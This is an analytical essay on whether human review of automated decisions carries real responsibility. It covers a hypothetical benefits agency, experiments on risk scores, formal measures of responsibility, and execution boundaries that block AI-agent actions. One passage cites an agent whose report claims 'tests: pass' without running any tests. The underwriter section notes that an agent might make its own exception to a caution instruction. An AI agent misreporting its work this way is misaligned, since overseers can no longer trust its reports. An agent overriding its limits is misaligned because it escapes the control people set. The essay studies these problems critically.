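Confirming the agency's 6,500 monthly suspensions at a minute per file takes about 108 hours, which is less than one full-time job. To review them more carefully, the agency could employ ten reviewers for 160 hours a month each, which would give them about 15 minutes per suspension. If the number of suspensions then grew tenfold, the same ten reviewers would have about 90 seconds for each.

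Whether 15 minutes is enough depends on what a proper check involves. Reading the wage record might take five minutes, but phoning the employer and the claimant might take thirty.

| Time for a proper check | H for ten reviewers (files a month) | G/H at 6,500 suspensions | G/H at 65,000 suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 19,200 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| 15 minutes | 6,400 | 1.0 | 10.2 |
| 30 minutes | 3,200 | 2.0 | 20.3 |

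To give each of 65,000 files 15 minutes, the agency would need about 102 reviewers.

Judging by the table, the reviewers could still check some files properly when they lack time to check them all. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, the ten reviewers could check 3,200 of the 6,500 files thoroughly and confirm the other 3,300 unread. About half the approvals would then follow a proper check. All of them become doubtful only if the reviewers spread their time evenly across the files, as an hourly quota forces them to do.

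The definition is hard to apply to a particular suspension, because any reviewer could have found the capacity to judge it properly by neglecting other files. The shortage of capacity is across the whole caseload, and someone is in charge of that. The manager can reduce G by raising t, and the agency can increase H by hiring. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that responsibility becomes "structurally undefined" when G far exceeds H. This seems too strong, because anyone who knows how many reviewers there are and still lets G exceed H is responsible for the empty approvals that follow.

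Their remedies support the same conclusion. An organisation can limit the rate of decisions to what people can check, which gives up much of the benefit of automation. It can make someone responsible for the results of a whole batch or system. Or it can let the system act on its own authority and treat any harm as the organisation's liability, although they admit that this gives up individual responsibility for single decisions.

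In March 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with the procedures Cigna would accept for it, and doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the system speeds up payment for routine procedures and denies nobody care, because the review takes place after treatment. This is a fair answer to the charge that patients went untreated, but some may still have had to pay the bill, and it doesn't explain what a doctor could judge about a claim in 1.2 seconds.

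### When more checks make review worse

Organisations often add automated checks after a failure, but Romanchuk and Bondar argue that this can weaken human review. A reviewer with fixed time will look at whatever is quickest to read, and a row of green ticks is much quicker to read than the code. Each new tick takes attention away from the code. Over time the team comes to treat reading the ticks as the review and loses the habit of looking further, so H falls even though nobody has left.

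The automated checks that a reviewer relies on may also verify very little. In one example, a program accepts an agent's work if the agent's report contains the words "tests: pass", whether or not the agent ran any tests. When something goes wrong, the reviewer points to the checks, but the checks depended on the agent's report, and nobody involved both authorised the change and understood it.

The benefits agency could make the same mistake. Suppose it adds checks that the claimant's name, address and bank details match its records. The woman whose employer reported her wages twice would pass all of them, and a reviewer with 90 seconds might take the ticks to mean that her file was in order.

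But automated checks also catch errors directly, which can make up for worse human review. Suppose that reviewers working without such checks would spot 30% of the 4,900 wrongful suspensions, or 1,470. New checks then catch half of the 4,900, and the reviewers grow careless and spot only 10% of the rest. The total caught rises to 2,695, so far fewer honest people lose their money. If the checks catch only 10% directly and the reviewers are just as careless, the total falls to 931. Romanchuk and Bondar give a plausible reason to expect worse review, but an organisation would need figures like these to know whether the checks catch enough errors to compensate.

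Even in the better case, the agency would be wrong to keep treating the reviewer's approval as a second safeguard, because reviewers now miss nine out of ten of the errors that the checks could not detect.

### People who had time and still misjudged the score

The vacuum model explains empty approval by a lack of capacity, mainly time, but experiments suggest that people often fail to correct a score even when nobody is hurrying them. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people online and gave each of them short profiles of 25 real criminal defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant, if released before trial, would be arrested again or fail to appear in court. Courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew the actual outcomes. They also showed a statistical model's estimate to some participants, chosen at random.

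Participants earned more for accurate estimates, according to the formula

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise.

| Who made the prediction | Average reward | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People shown the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The score alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

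Seeing the score improved people's predictions, but they would have done better still by copying it, so their corrections made the predictions worse on average. Their opinions of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to how accurate it had been on their 25 defendants, and the more confident they were in their predictions, the less accurate those predictions tended to be.

When the score was higher than the average estimate of people who hadn't seen it, it also pulled participants' predictions upwards about 26% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. This was partly because participants reacted to prior convictions, which the score had already taken into account and which were more common among the black defendants. A human check can thus add a bias that the score did not have.

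The task was very hard, which limits what we can learn from the experiment. Answering 50% every time would have earned 0.75, almost as much as the unaided participants got. If the 500 defendants in the experiment broke the terms as often as those in the full data set (about 30%), answering 30% every time would have earned about 0.79. Nobody had much skill at the task, and 25 cases is a small sample for judging a model.

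In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen tried several ways of presenting the score and structuring the task, and added a second task about loans. Almost all of these variations made predictions more accurate, but none led people to rely on the score more when it was accurate and less when it was wrong.

A risk score can also change how people weigh risk against other goals. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant must consider the defendant's liberty as well as predict what they will do. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separated the prediction from the decision in an experiment with 2,140 members of the public. Seeing a score made participants' predictions more accurate but also changed how they acted on a given level of perceived risk.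 In a simulated government loan scheme, they became more cautious at every level of risk, which cut the aid they gave by 8.3%. In the pretrial release task, they reacted more sharply to increases in risk, and the racial gap in detention grew by 1.9%.

In the benefits example, each reviewer has a private cut-off, and seeing a fraud score may lower it. The manager might keep t at 0.80 and believe that the caseworkers are balancing fraud against hardship, without realising that the score has led them to give fraud more weight. This would make their approval less valuable as an independent judgement, even if they had plenty of time.

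The screen may also affect how responsible caseworkers feel. Green and Chen cite earlier research describing automation as a "moral buffer" between people and the effects of their decisions, because operators come to think the machine is in charge. Caseworkers who think this have less reason to look for mistakes.

None of these participants was a professional, and professionals do not always defer. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release people before trial. According to Green and Chen's summary of a study by Megan Stevenson, the tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants. The share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then drifted back towards its earlier level.

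The Kentucky judges were not rubber-stamping the score, since they frequently used their authority to reject its recommendations. But frequent refusal doesn't prove good judgement. A judge may end up in the newspapers for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but will probably never find out that someone they detained would have caused no trouble. That difference could explain much of the pattern of refusals, even if the judges didn't weigh individual cases carefully. The benefits agency's caseworkers may have a similar reason to confirm suspensions, if an auditor is more likely to find a fraud they let through than an honest person they cut off.

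### Child-welfare workers who caught the errors

The best counter-evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse the county should investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home reached 18, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline the case.

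The county later found that a technical fault had fed the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros where a family had a record. Most of the errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) could therefore compare the score each worker saw with the score the tool should have shown. They studied 11,802 calls in which workers had a real choice.

Workers called for an investigation in 66% of all the cases labelled mandatory, and in 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were much better at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they called for an investigation in almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, and in only about 30% of the others. Social workers later opened a child-welfare case or provided services in more than half of the investigations where the score had been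 too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range. This suggests the workers had noticed real problems and were not just disagreeing with the tool at random.

These results are less comforting for the woman in the benefits example, whose score was too high. The Allegheny workers still investigated most of the families whose label was a mistake, and outside the highest range of scores they showed no clear ability to spot overestimates. The study also measures errors against the tool's own corrected score, so it can't show whether the workers caught cases where the tool worked as designed and was still wrong.

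De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Workers heard the call itself and had time to look up the family's records in a separate system, which did not have the fault. They had also learned to assess cases before the tool existed. The researchers leave open whether workers who have always had a score would do as well.

This suggests one reason the online participants did so poorly. Their profiles contained the five facts the model had already used, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had almost nothing useful to add. The call workers, by contrast, knew things that were not reflected in the score. A reviewer at the benefits agency who sees only a name and a score has even less to go on than the online participants, and having 15 minutes instead of one would change little. A reviewer who could see the wage record might notice two identical payments from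 the same employer in a few seconds.

So a reviewer's capacity, H, depends on what they can see as well as how long they have. Romanchuk and Bondar include access to the original evidence in their definition of capacity, but they treat it mainly as something that runs out as volume grows. Yet the agency could have designed a screen that left its reviewers with no capacity at any volume.

### The crumple zone

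A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame. The term fits best when that person had little control over what happened, so it fits the caseworker better than it fits the Uber operator in Tempe, who could have braked.

In one example from Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial-recognition match that was plainly wrong. Green (2021) recounts in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that all three companies behind the system immediately blamed the investigators. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

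The investigators deserved some blame, because they could have checked the match and didn't. But the chief and the vendors had given a tool that was nearly always wrong to people under pressure to solve crimes. If 96 of every 100 matches are wrong, the department can expect officers to act on a bad one eventually. Those who chose the tool are responsible for that risk, just as the manager at the benefits agency is responsible for an error rate.

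Green argues that laws requiring human oversight encourage this pattern. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and policies. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automation, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Most of the research he reviews suggests that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. He concludes that the policies give officials false confidence in poor systems and move responsibility from the leaders who choose a system to the staff who use it. An agency can then promote the software as more accurate than people, but point to the staff overseeing it when someone complains about its mistakes.

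Green's clearest legal example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the court let judges use the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion, although that discretion did not make the score any better. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to show a judge a score that may not change any.

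The evidence that oversight often fails is fairly strong, although much of it comes from volunteers in simulated tasks. Green uses cases and argument to support the further claim that oversight rules lead governments to adopt worse systems, but he doesn't compare places with and without such rules. Without them, some agencies might have bought the same software and had nobody check it. The Allegheny study gives a reason to keep people involved, because workers there partly corrected a fault that no one had planned for.

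Green would also keep people in these decisions. He would require an agency to justify a system in writing before using it, show evidence that any planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. The people who choose the system would then have to answer for the quality of the review, which those in Detroit had avoided doing.

### What a reviewer needs

Approving a decision makes a person responsible for it only if they could have reached a different conclusion and acted on it. This requires five things, and the caseworker who confirmed the woman's suspension had at most one of them, competence.

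| Requirement | What the caseworker had | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One minute | As long as a proper check of that kind of case takes |
| Information | A name and a score | The wage record, and the claimant's account of it |
| Competence | Unknown | Practice in judging claims without a score, and knowledge of the model's common errors |
| Power to refuse | A refusal sent the file to a colleague | A refusal keeps the payment going unless someone gives new reasons |
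| Protection | None against a manager who wanted faster work | No penalty for an honest refusal, even if the claim later proves fraudulent |

The policies that Green studied cover parts of this list. None of those that call for meaningful oversight defines the term precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green warns that explaining a system's reasoning can backfire. In several experiments, people who saw an explanation trusted the system more even when it was wrong. The original wage record would therefore probably help a reviewer more than a sentence explaining the model's high score.

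The claimant is often the best source of information. Ji complains that debates about oversight focus on the professional who uses the system and neglect the person it affects. At the benefits agency, a phone call to the woman might have revealed the duplicate wages before anyone stopped her payments.

Competence is hard to keep up because staff who always start from a score get little practice at judging without one. A promising remedy is for reviewers to record a preliminary decision before they see the score. Green cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithms. But it takes extra time, so the agency has to accept fewer files per reviewer.

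Some official guidance treats constant agreement as a warning sign that the human role is only nominal. But counting refusals can mislead, as the Kentucky judges show. At the benefits agency, about 75% of the people the model flags are innocent, so a perfect reviewer would refuse about three in four suspensions. A manager who saw those figures might well suspect the reviewer of being too lenient before suspecting the model, so the reviewer would most need protection when reviewing correctly. Green advises repairing or withdrawing a system that needs so many refusals.

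The effort of refusing also matters. In Allegheny County, a worker could accept a mandatory investigation alone but needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. That rule may be reasonable when a child could die if a case is missed. At the benefits agency, it would push reviewers towards suspension, which does the immediate harm. The agency could reverse the rule by requiring a second signature to suspend benefits instead of to refuse a suspension. But a second signature adds little if the second person sees the same score and no more of the file than the first, and the same is true of an approval at an execution boundary.

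The reviewer controls few of these conditions. Managers set the batch size, designers choose what appears on the screen, and senior officials decide what happens to staff who refuse. If they fail to provide what a real review needs, they are responsible for the nominal approvals that result, regardless of who signs them.

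## Can dilution be measured?

A second signature adds a safeguard but also another person to share the blame. The bystander experiments can't show whether that makes each person less responsible. Several computer scientists have tried to settle such questions with definitions and numbers. Their answers depend on whether responsibility is a fixed amount that people divide or something each person can hold in full.

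### How close each person came to preventing the harm

A choice usually either counts as a cause of an outcome or doesn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a measure of how decisive it was. They count the smallest number of other things, k, that would have had to be different before changing this one choice would have changed the outcome. A cause then has a degree of responsibility of

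1 / (k + 1)

and anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single voter could have changed the result. But if five of them had voted for the loser, the score would have been 6–5, and each of the other six would have been decisive. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the actual result is 6–5, k is 0 for each of the six who voted for the winner, and their degree of responsibility is 1.

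These degrees aren't shares of anything. They add up to 11/6 after the 11–0 vote and to 6 after the 6–5 vote.

Suppose that four teams at the benefits agency each run a program that can stop a payment on its own, and all four programs wrongly stop the same woman's payment on the same night. One team's program would have been decisive only if the other three had not stopped the payment, so k is 3 and each team has a degree of 1/4. Suppose instead that four reviewers check her file in turn, and all four miss the error. Any one of them could have prevented the harm alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. A fifth reviewer who also missed the error would have a degree of 1 too, and would not lower anyone else's. On this measure, adding reviewers doesn't dilute responsibility, even if every reviewer feels that the others make their own mistake less serious.

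That result assumes that each reviewer could have stopped the suspension. The caseworker in the benefits example could object that refusing would have sent the file to a colleague, who would have confirmed it. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. In their more detailed model, Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 if we may hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, and 1/2 if we rule that out because his aim is perfect.

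The caseworker's degree likewise depends on what we hold fixed. The colleague did not confirm this file, because it never reached them. If we keep that fact and imagine the caseworker refusing, the payment continues, so the caseworker has a degree of 1. If we assume instead that the colleague would have confirmed it, we have to change the colleague's behaviour too, and the degree falls to 1/2. With nine such colleagues in line, it would be 1/10. The manager has a degree of 1 in all these versions, since a cut-off of 0.85 alone would have kept the woman's payments going.

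In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) regards this dependence on the model as an advantage because it focuses the argument on which description of the case is better. That seems right, but an agency that wants to protect someone can also choose the description that favors that person.

The formula is also a choice. Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that 1/2ᵏ may sometimes be closer to our intuitions. That would give each voter in the 11–0 election 1/32 instead of 1/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, writes that the original measure matches the way people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level". Halpern adds that, according to later research, people also consider how many ways there are to make someone decisive. The measure may therefore rank people sensibly, but there is little reason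 to trust the exact fractions.

The degree also doesn't measure moral responsibility. The employer who reported the wages twice and the manager both have a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the other options they had, and concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

### Dividing responsibility into shares

A voter for the winner in a 100–99 election has a degree of responsibility of 1, as does the only voter in a 1–0 election. Chockler and Halpern recognise that the first voter might object, "I wasn't the only one who voted for him!" They suggest that the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing something among the members of a group, could distinguish the two cases. If the people involved changed their choices one at a time, in random order, each person's share would be the probability that their change reverses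 the outcome. The shares always add up to 1.

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) uses this method and compares it with Chockler and Halpern's. Suppose that cancelling a wrongful suspension takes a supervisor and either of two caseworkers, and none of them acts. Under Chockler and Halpern's method, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one other person would also have had to act. The Shapley value gives the supervisor 2/3 and each caseworker 1/6, because the suspension could not have been cancelled without the supervisor.

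Applied to the earlier cases, the two methods give these results:

| Case | k | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote, each voter | 5 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 6–5 vote, each winning voter | 0 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Four triggers, any one sufficient | 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Four safeguards, all of which failed | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the method. If responsibility is divided into shares, adding a fifth reviewer cuts everyone's share from 1/4 to 1/5, however easily each of them could have saved the payment. The method itself produces this dilution. Shares are useful for splitting a bill among the reviewers, but the claimant wants to know who could have prevented her suspension, and any of the four could have.

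### What people believed

A person can cause harm without any way of knowing that they would. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame. They take every situation the person considered possible before acting, multiply the degree of responsibility in each by its probability, and add up the results.

Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But each marksman thought there was a one-in-ten chance that his own shot would kill, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

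The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs we use. Suppose that the caseworker has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the woman's suspension. If the caseworker read her score of 0.83 as an 83% chance of fraud, that left a 17% chance that she was honest, so the degree of blame for suspending an honest person is 0.17. Anyone who had corrected the score for the rarity of fraud would have put the chance that she was honest at about 91%, which gives a degree of blame of 0.91 for the same click. Chockler and Halpern describe the same problem with a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its dangers. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 on the beliefs the doctor had, but high on the beliefs that a lawyer might say the doctor should have had. The formula doesn't determine which set of beliefs to use. At the benefits agency, it seems fairer to apply the corrected figure to the manager than to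 the caseworker.

The degree of blame also depends on the outcome in question. When the manager set the cut-off, any particular honest claimant had a 5% chance of being wrongly suspended that month, so the manager's degree of blame for suspending that person is 0.05. The manager's degree of blame for suspending more than 4,000 honest people is almost exactly 1. A manager who talks only about individual cases can therefore make a nearly certain harm look unlikely.

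Calculating the degree of blame after the harm, using what we know by then, can also help. After the agency's model first retrained, the update caused 1,400 of the 6,300 wrongful suspensions a month. If nobody can tell which 1,400, the update's degree of blame for any one of the 6,300 is 1,400/6,300, or about 0.22.

### Gaps and diffusion

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a stricter test that does not assign fractions of responsibility. A person is responsible for a bad outcome if they had an action available that would have guaranteed a good one, whatever the people after them did. The process has a responsibility gap if nobody meets this test, and diffusion of responsibility if two or more people meet it for the same outcome.

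In one example of diffusion, two factories pollute a river, and the fish die only if both factories pollute. Each factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so each is responsible, but each can blame the other.

Their example of a gap is a salsa competition in which a woman and a man from each team must wear the same colour. Teammates Ann, Bob and Charles choose their costumes independently and turn up in red, white and blue. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so none is responsible. If Ann instead chooses first and the men follow, Bob and Charles could each have matched her, so both are responsible and there is diffusion instead of a gap. If Ann chooses last, only she can guarantee a match, and she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified.

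The benefits agency's two signature rules illustrate the same problems. Suppose that refusing a suspension takes both a caseworker and a supervisor, and the caseworker confirms the suspension without involving the supervisor. The process has a gap because the caseworker could not have guaranteed the payment, since the supervisor might have overruled a refusal, and the supervisor had no say. Jiang and Naumov describe the same structure in states where a death-row prisoner gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it, and they show that changing who decides first doesn't remove the gap. If suspending someone takes two signatures instead, the process has diffusion because each signer could have prevented the suspension.

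Someone may still be to blame when there is a formal gap. The caseworker who confirmed the suspension did nothing to help the claimant, and the chance that a supervisor would have overruled a refusal to confirm it seems a weak excuse. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the caseworker's degree of responsibility would be 1 if the supervisor would have agreed to the refusal, and 1/2 otherwise.

Jiang and Naumov treat gaps and diffusion as generally undesirable, but diffusion may be worth accepting. The rule that creates it also gives the claimant two people who can each save her payment. Their proof shows that avoiding both problems requires that once someone can guarantee a good outcome, their choice settles the outcome either way. If a later person could still prevent the harm, both would be responsible. A process without gaps or diffusion therefore has no later check on the person who decides.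 That person may also have little information or time, because the definition of responsibility depends only on which actions were available. The last official with a confirm button could meet that definition while giving only nominal approval.

### Checking a real organisation

Jiang and Naumov's main results are about how hard it is to check a process for these problems when the process is described by a compact logical formula. They prove that checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete and checking for gaps is Π₃-complete. The subscript is the number of alternating layers of "for every choice" and "there is some choice" in the question. Computer scientists generally believe that no method can answer every question of either kind quickly. Surprisingly, checking that a process has neither problem is only Π₂-complete, because such a process must have the simple structure just described.

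These results apply to the hardest cases, but many real processes are small. Five people with two options each can act in only 32 ways, and a computer can quickly check them all. Forty yes-or-no decisions can combine in over a trillion ways, and each extra decision doubles the number. A large organisation's structure might still make the check easy, but this isn't guaranteed.

Writing an accurate formula would probably be harder than checking it. Jiang and Naumov assume that each person acts once, in a fixed order, knowing all the earlier choices. But at the benefits agency, the vendor updates the model, the manager adjusts the cut-off and caseworkers pass files around, all without knowing what the others have done. The definitions are more useful for comparing two simple rules, as with the signatures, than for certifying a whole agency.

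### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim to prove that some groups of people and AI agents have no legitimate way to allocate responsibility. They call this the Accountability Incompleteness Theorem. They consider an allocation legitimate only if it satisfies four axioms.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only those whose actions affected the outcome bear any responsibility |
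| Foreseeability bound | No one's share is larger than the probability they could have given the outcome, based on their own action and what they knew |
| Non-vacuity | At least one share reaches a set minimum |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 1 |

The theorem applies only to feedback loops that contain at least one human and one AI agent. The benefits agency's investigators and its retraining model form such a loop. C_min is the smallest loop of this kind in the system, and |C_min| is the number of humans and AI agents in it.

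Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest result among the AI agents in such loops. The theorem states that no allocation can satisfy all four axioms if

Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|

The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.67 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten.

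The proof starts with outcomes that depend only on the members of the loop, so by attributability nobody else can bear responsibility for them. Each member has to predict what the AI agents will do, and Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no one can give the outcome a probability above 1 − Λ. The foreseeability bound then limits each member's share of responsibility to 1 − Λ, and the total to |C_min| × (1 − Λ). In a loop of three with Λ at 0.70, each member can bear at most 0.30, and all three together at most 0.90. At least a tenth of the responsibility then belongs to no one, so completeness fails. The contradiction follows without assuming non-vacuity.

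If people review an AI system's output but the system doesn't adapt to their responses, there is no loop and the theorem doesn't apply, however autonomous the system is.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 synthetic systems, each with five humans and five AI agents connected at random. They found unallocated responsibility in every system above the threshold and in none below it. However, they calculated the unallocated part as 1 − |C_min| × (1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ is above the threshold, so the test could hardly have come out differently. They say that the test checks only the model's internal consistency, and that testing the model on real systems would require measuring the autonomy of deployed AI agents.

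### How much depends on the axioms

The foreseeability bound is the most questionable axiom. Suppose someone loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. The shooter could have given this outcome a probability of only 1/6, so the bound limits the shooter's share of responsibility to 1/6. Nobody else affected the outcome, so the shares can't add up to 1, and the axioms conflict even without a machine or loop. Foreseeability normally requires only that a person could have recognised a serious risk. It doesn't usually limit their share of responsibility to the probability of the harm.

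The revolver example also casts doubt on the claim that a legitimate allocation always exists below the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga's proof requires the members' probabilities to add up to at least 1. They take this requirement from a legal test of causation, but that test sets no minimum for how well anyone could predict the result.

Autonomy does not seem to limit the prediction of common outcomes. If a loop wrongly suspends some honest people in 95 months out of 100, a manager who has seen its record can predict next month's harm without understanding the AI agents. Autonomy more plausibly limits the prediction of rare or novel outcomes, which is where Matthias located the responsibility gap.

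Strangely, the theorem also implies that an organisation could escape the impossibility by routing the work through more people who each understand only a little of it, although this would worsen the problem of many hands. With Λ at 0.80, a loop of three people can absorb at most 0.60 of the responsibility, but a loop of six can absorb up to 1.20.

The threshold also doesn't show when humans can answer for the whole outcome, because Tibebu and Shemtaga's proposed rule can assign shares of responsibility to software. In one of their examples, a physician and two medical AI systems form a loop, with Λ at 0.175 and a threshold of 0.67. If all three could predict an outcome equally well, the rule would make the physician one-third responsible and the two systems together two-thirds.

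Attributability excludes some of the people we would most want to question. For example, the manager who switched on monthly retraining isn't part of the loop between the model and the investigators. Tibebu and Shemtaga take the workings of that loop as given, so in their analysis someone outside it has no effect on the outcomes that the loop alone determines. But the loop wouldn't exist if the manager had left retraining off.

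They also claim that transparency and audits can't solve the problem while autonomy stays the same. This is true largely because of how they define autonomy. If an AI agent scores 0.9 for independent action and 0.8 for independent beliefs, its autonomy is the product, 0.72, which is above the threshold for a loop of three. Better records that let its supervisor follow its reasoning might lower the belief score to 0.7. Its autonomy would then be 0.63, below the threshold, even though it acts as freely as before.

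### Why joint liability falls outside the theorem

Completeness requires the shares of responsibility to add up to exactly a fixed total. Tibebu and Shemtaga show that relaxing this axiom helps only a little. If the shares need to reach only 0.9, the threshold for a loop of three rises from about 0.67 to 0.70. Removing the axiom would end the contradiction, but it would leave part of the responsibility with no one.

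Joint liability is another way to cover the whole harm. It can make each of several wrongdoers liable to the victim for all of an indivisible harm, so two defendants may each owe 100%. Tibebu and Shemtaga say their theorem concerns "single-locus" accountability, but their axioms allow any number of people to share responsibility, provided each has an individual share and the shares add up to 1. The two defendants' liabilities add up to 200%, which violates completeness. Neither liability is limited to the probability that the defendant could have assigned to the outcome, which violates the foreseeability bound. The theorem can't rule out joint liability because such a rule doesn't meet these conditions.

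Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint liability in support of completeness because it leaves no part of a harm uncovered, but it does this without dividing the harm into individual shares. They also present it as a precedent for the collective arrangements they think autonomous systems will need, and accept that the impossibility disappears if attributability requires only that the group as a whole affected the outcome. If joint liability applied to the vendor and the benefits agency, the woman could recover her full loss from either, and they could argue afterwards about who should have caught the error.

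## How a hard execution boundary works

An execution boundary blocks an action until the action meets stated conditions or someone permits it. It works before any harm occurs, whereas joint liability determines who pays afterward.

### One action from proposal to record

*From Capabilities to Responsibilities* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes such a boundary. An AI agent works as an underwriter on London's commercial insurance market and proposes which properties to insure and for what premium. It has authority to insure properties worth up to £10 million. It receives an application for a property worth £15 million.

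The agent reads the documents and writes an explanation of the risk for people to read. It then fills in a form with fixed fields for the property's value, the premium and the type of business. At the 2% rate in the article's sample settings, the agent proposes a premium of £300,000. It has no credentials for the systems that issue policies, so it can only submit the form.

A separate program compares the form with the agent's written limits and ignores the explanation. Since £15 million exceeds the £10 million limit, the program blocks the policy and escalates the case to a senior underwriter, who sees the proposal and the reason for the block. The senior underwriter can override the block, change the proposal or abandon it. Before an override takes effect, the program checks that the facts haven't changed too much since the agent read them.

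| Step | £2 million property | £15 million property |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent proposes to insure it | The agent proposes to insure it |
| Fixed description | Value £2 million, premium £40,000 | Value £15 million, premium £300,000 |
| Check against limits | Within £10 million | Over £10 million |
| Result | Permitted | Escalated |
| Execution | The system issues the policy | The system issues it only after an override and a second check |
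| Record | What the agent saw, what the check found and what happened | The same, with the senior underwriter's decision |

A company could also have the program refuse some proposals outright, such as cover for a fireworks factory, which the sample limits prohibit.

The fixed description matters because ordinary language often doesn't specify the exact action. Armesto and Kolb (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of Intent* that "notify the customer" may mean drafting a message, sending it or asking for approval. A program can't check the instruction against a limit until it is clear which of these the agent proposes.

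### Instructions, warnings and emergency stops

The program blocks any proposal above the limit, even if the agent reports 99% confidence in it. If the insurer instead told the agent to be careful with large properties, the agent would interpret the instruction itself and might find a good reason to make an exception.

A warning leaves the decision to whoever sees it. The benefits agency could warn its caseworkers that a sudden jump in income may be a data error. A caseworker with sixty files to confirm in an hour could dismiss the warning, and the claimant would still lose her money.

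An emergency stop helps only if someone uses it in time. The operator in Tempe had seconds to notice the car's mistake and brake, and the car drove on while she did nothing. If nobody responds at an execution boundary, the action doesn't happen.

### Default-block

Jing Liu (2026), in *LERA*, calls this arrangement default-block. Under the opposite arrangement, default-execute, an action goes ahead unless someone stops it.

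The difference matters most when reviewers run out of time. Suppose the benefits agency's ten reviewers can properly check only 3,200 of the month's 6,500 flagged claims, and pick them at random. Under default-execute, the agency suspends the other 3,300 claimants without anyone reading their files, and about 2,490 of them are honest. Under default-block, all 3,300 keep receiving payments until someone checks their claims. The agency therefore keeps paying about 810 fraudulent claims, which costs roughly £650,000. The manager considers a wrongful suspension four times as bad as a missed fraud, so by that standard default-block is much better here.

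Somebody still has to choose which action to block. If the agency put the boundary before each monthly payment instead of each suspension, blocking by default would leave honest people without money until a reviewer reached their files. Blocking by default protects people only where inaction is the safer option, and inaction isn't a simple option for a car travelling at 43 mph.

### Judgement as a condition of action

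Liu's paper, dated 11 January 2026, makes the strongest claim for execution boundaries. It starts by distinguishing optimisation, which means finding the best way to reach an objective, from judgement, which means deciding whether the system should act at all in the circumstances. At the benefits agency, adjusting t might improve the balance between missed frauds and wrongful suspensions, but it wouldn't settle whether a score is a good enough reason to stop someone's income.

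Automated systems have components for objectives, optimisation, execution and feedback, but Liu argues that they have none in which judgement must take place. Organisations add human review at the edges of the system, where they can skip it under pressure or fill in the record afterwards. Liu's proposed remedy is to make execution impossible until judgement is complete.

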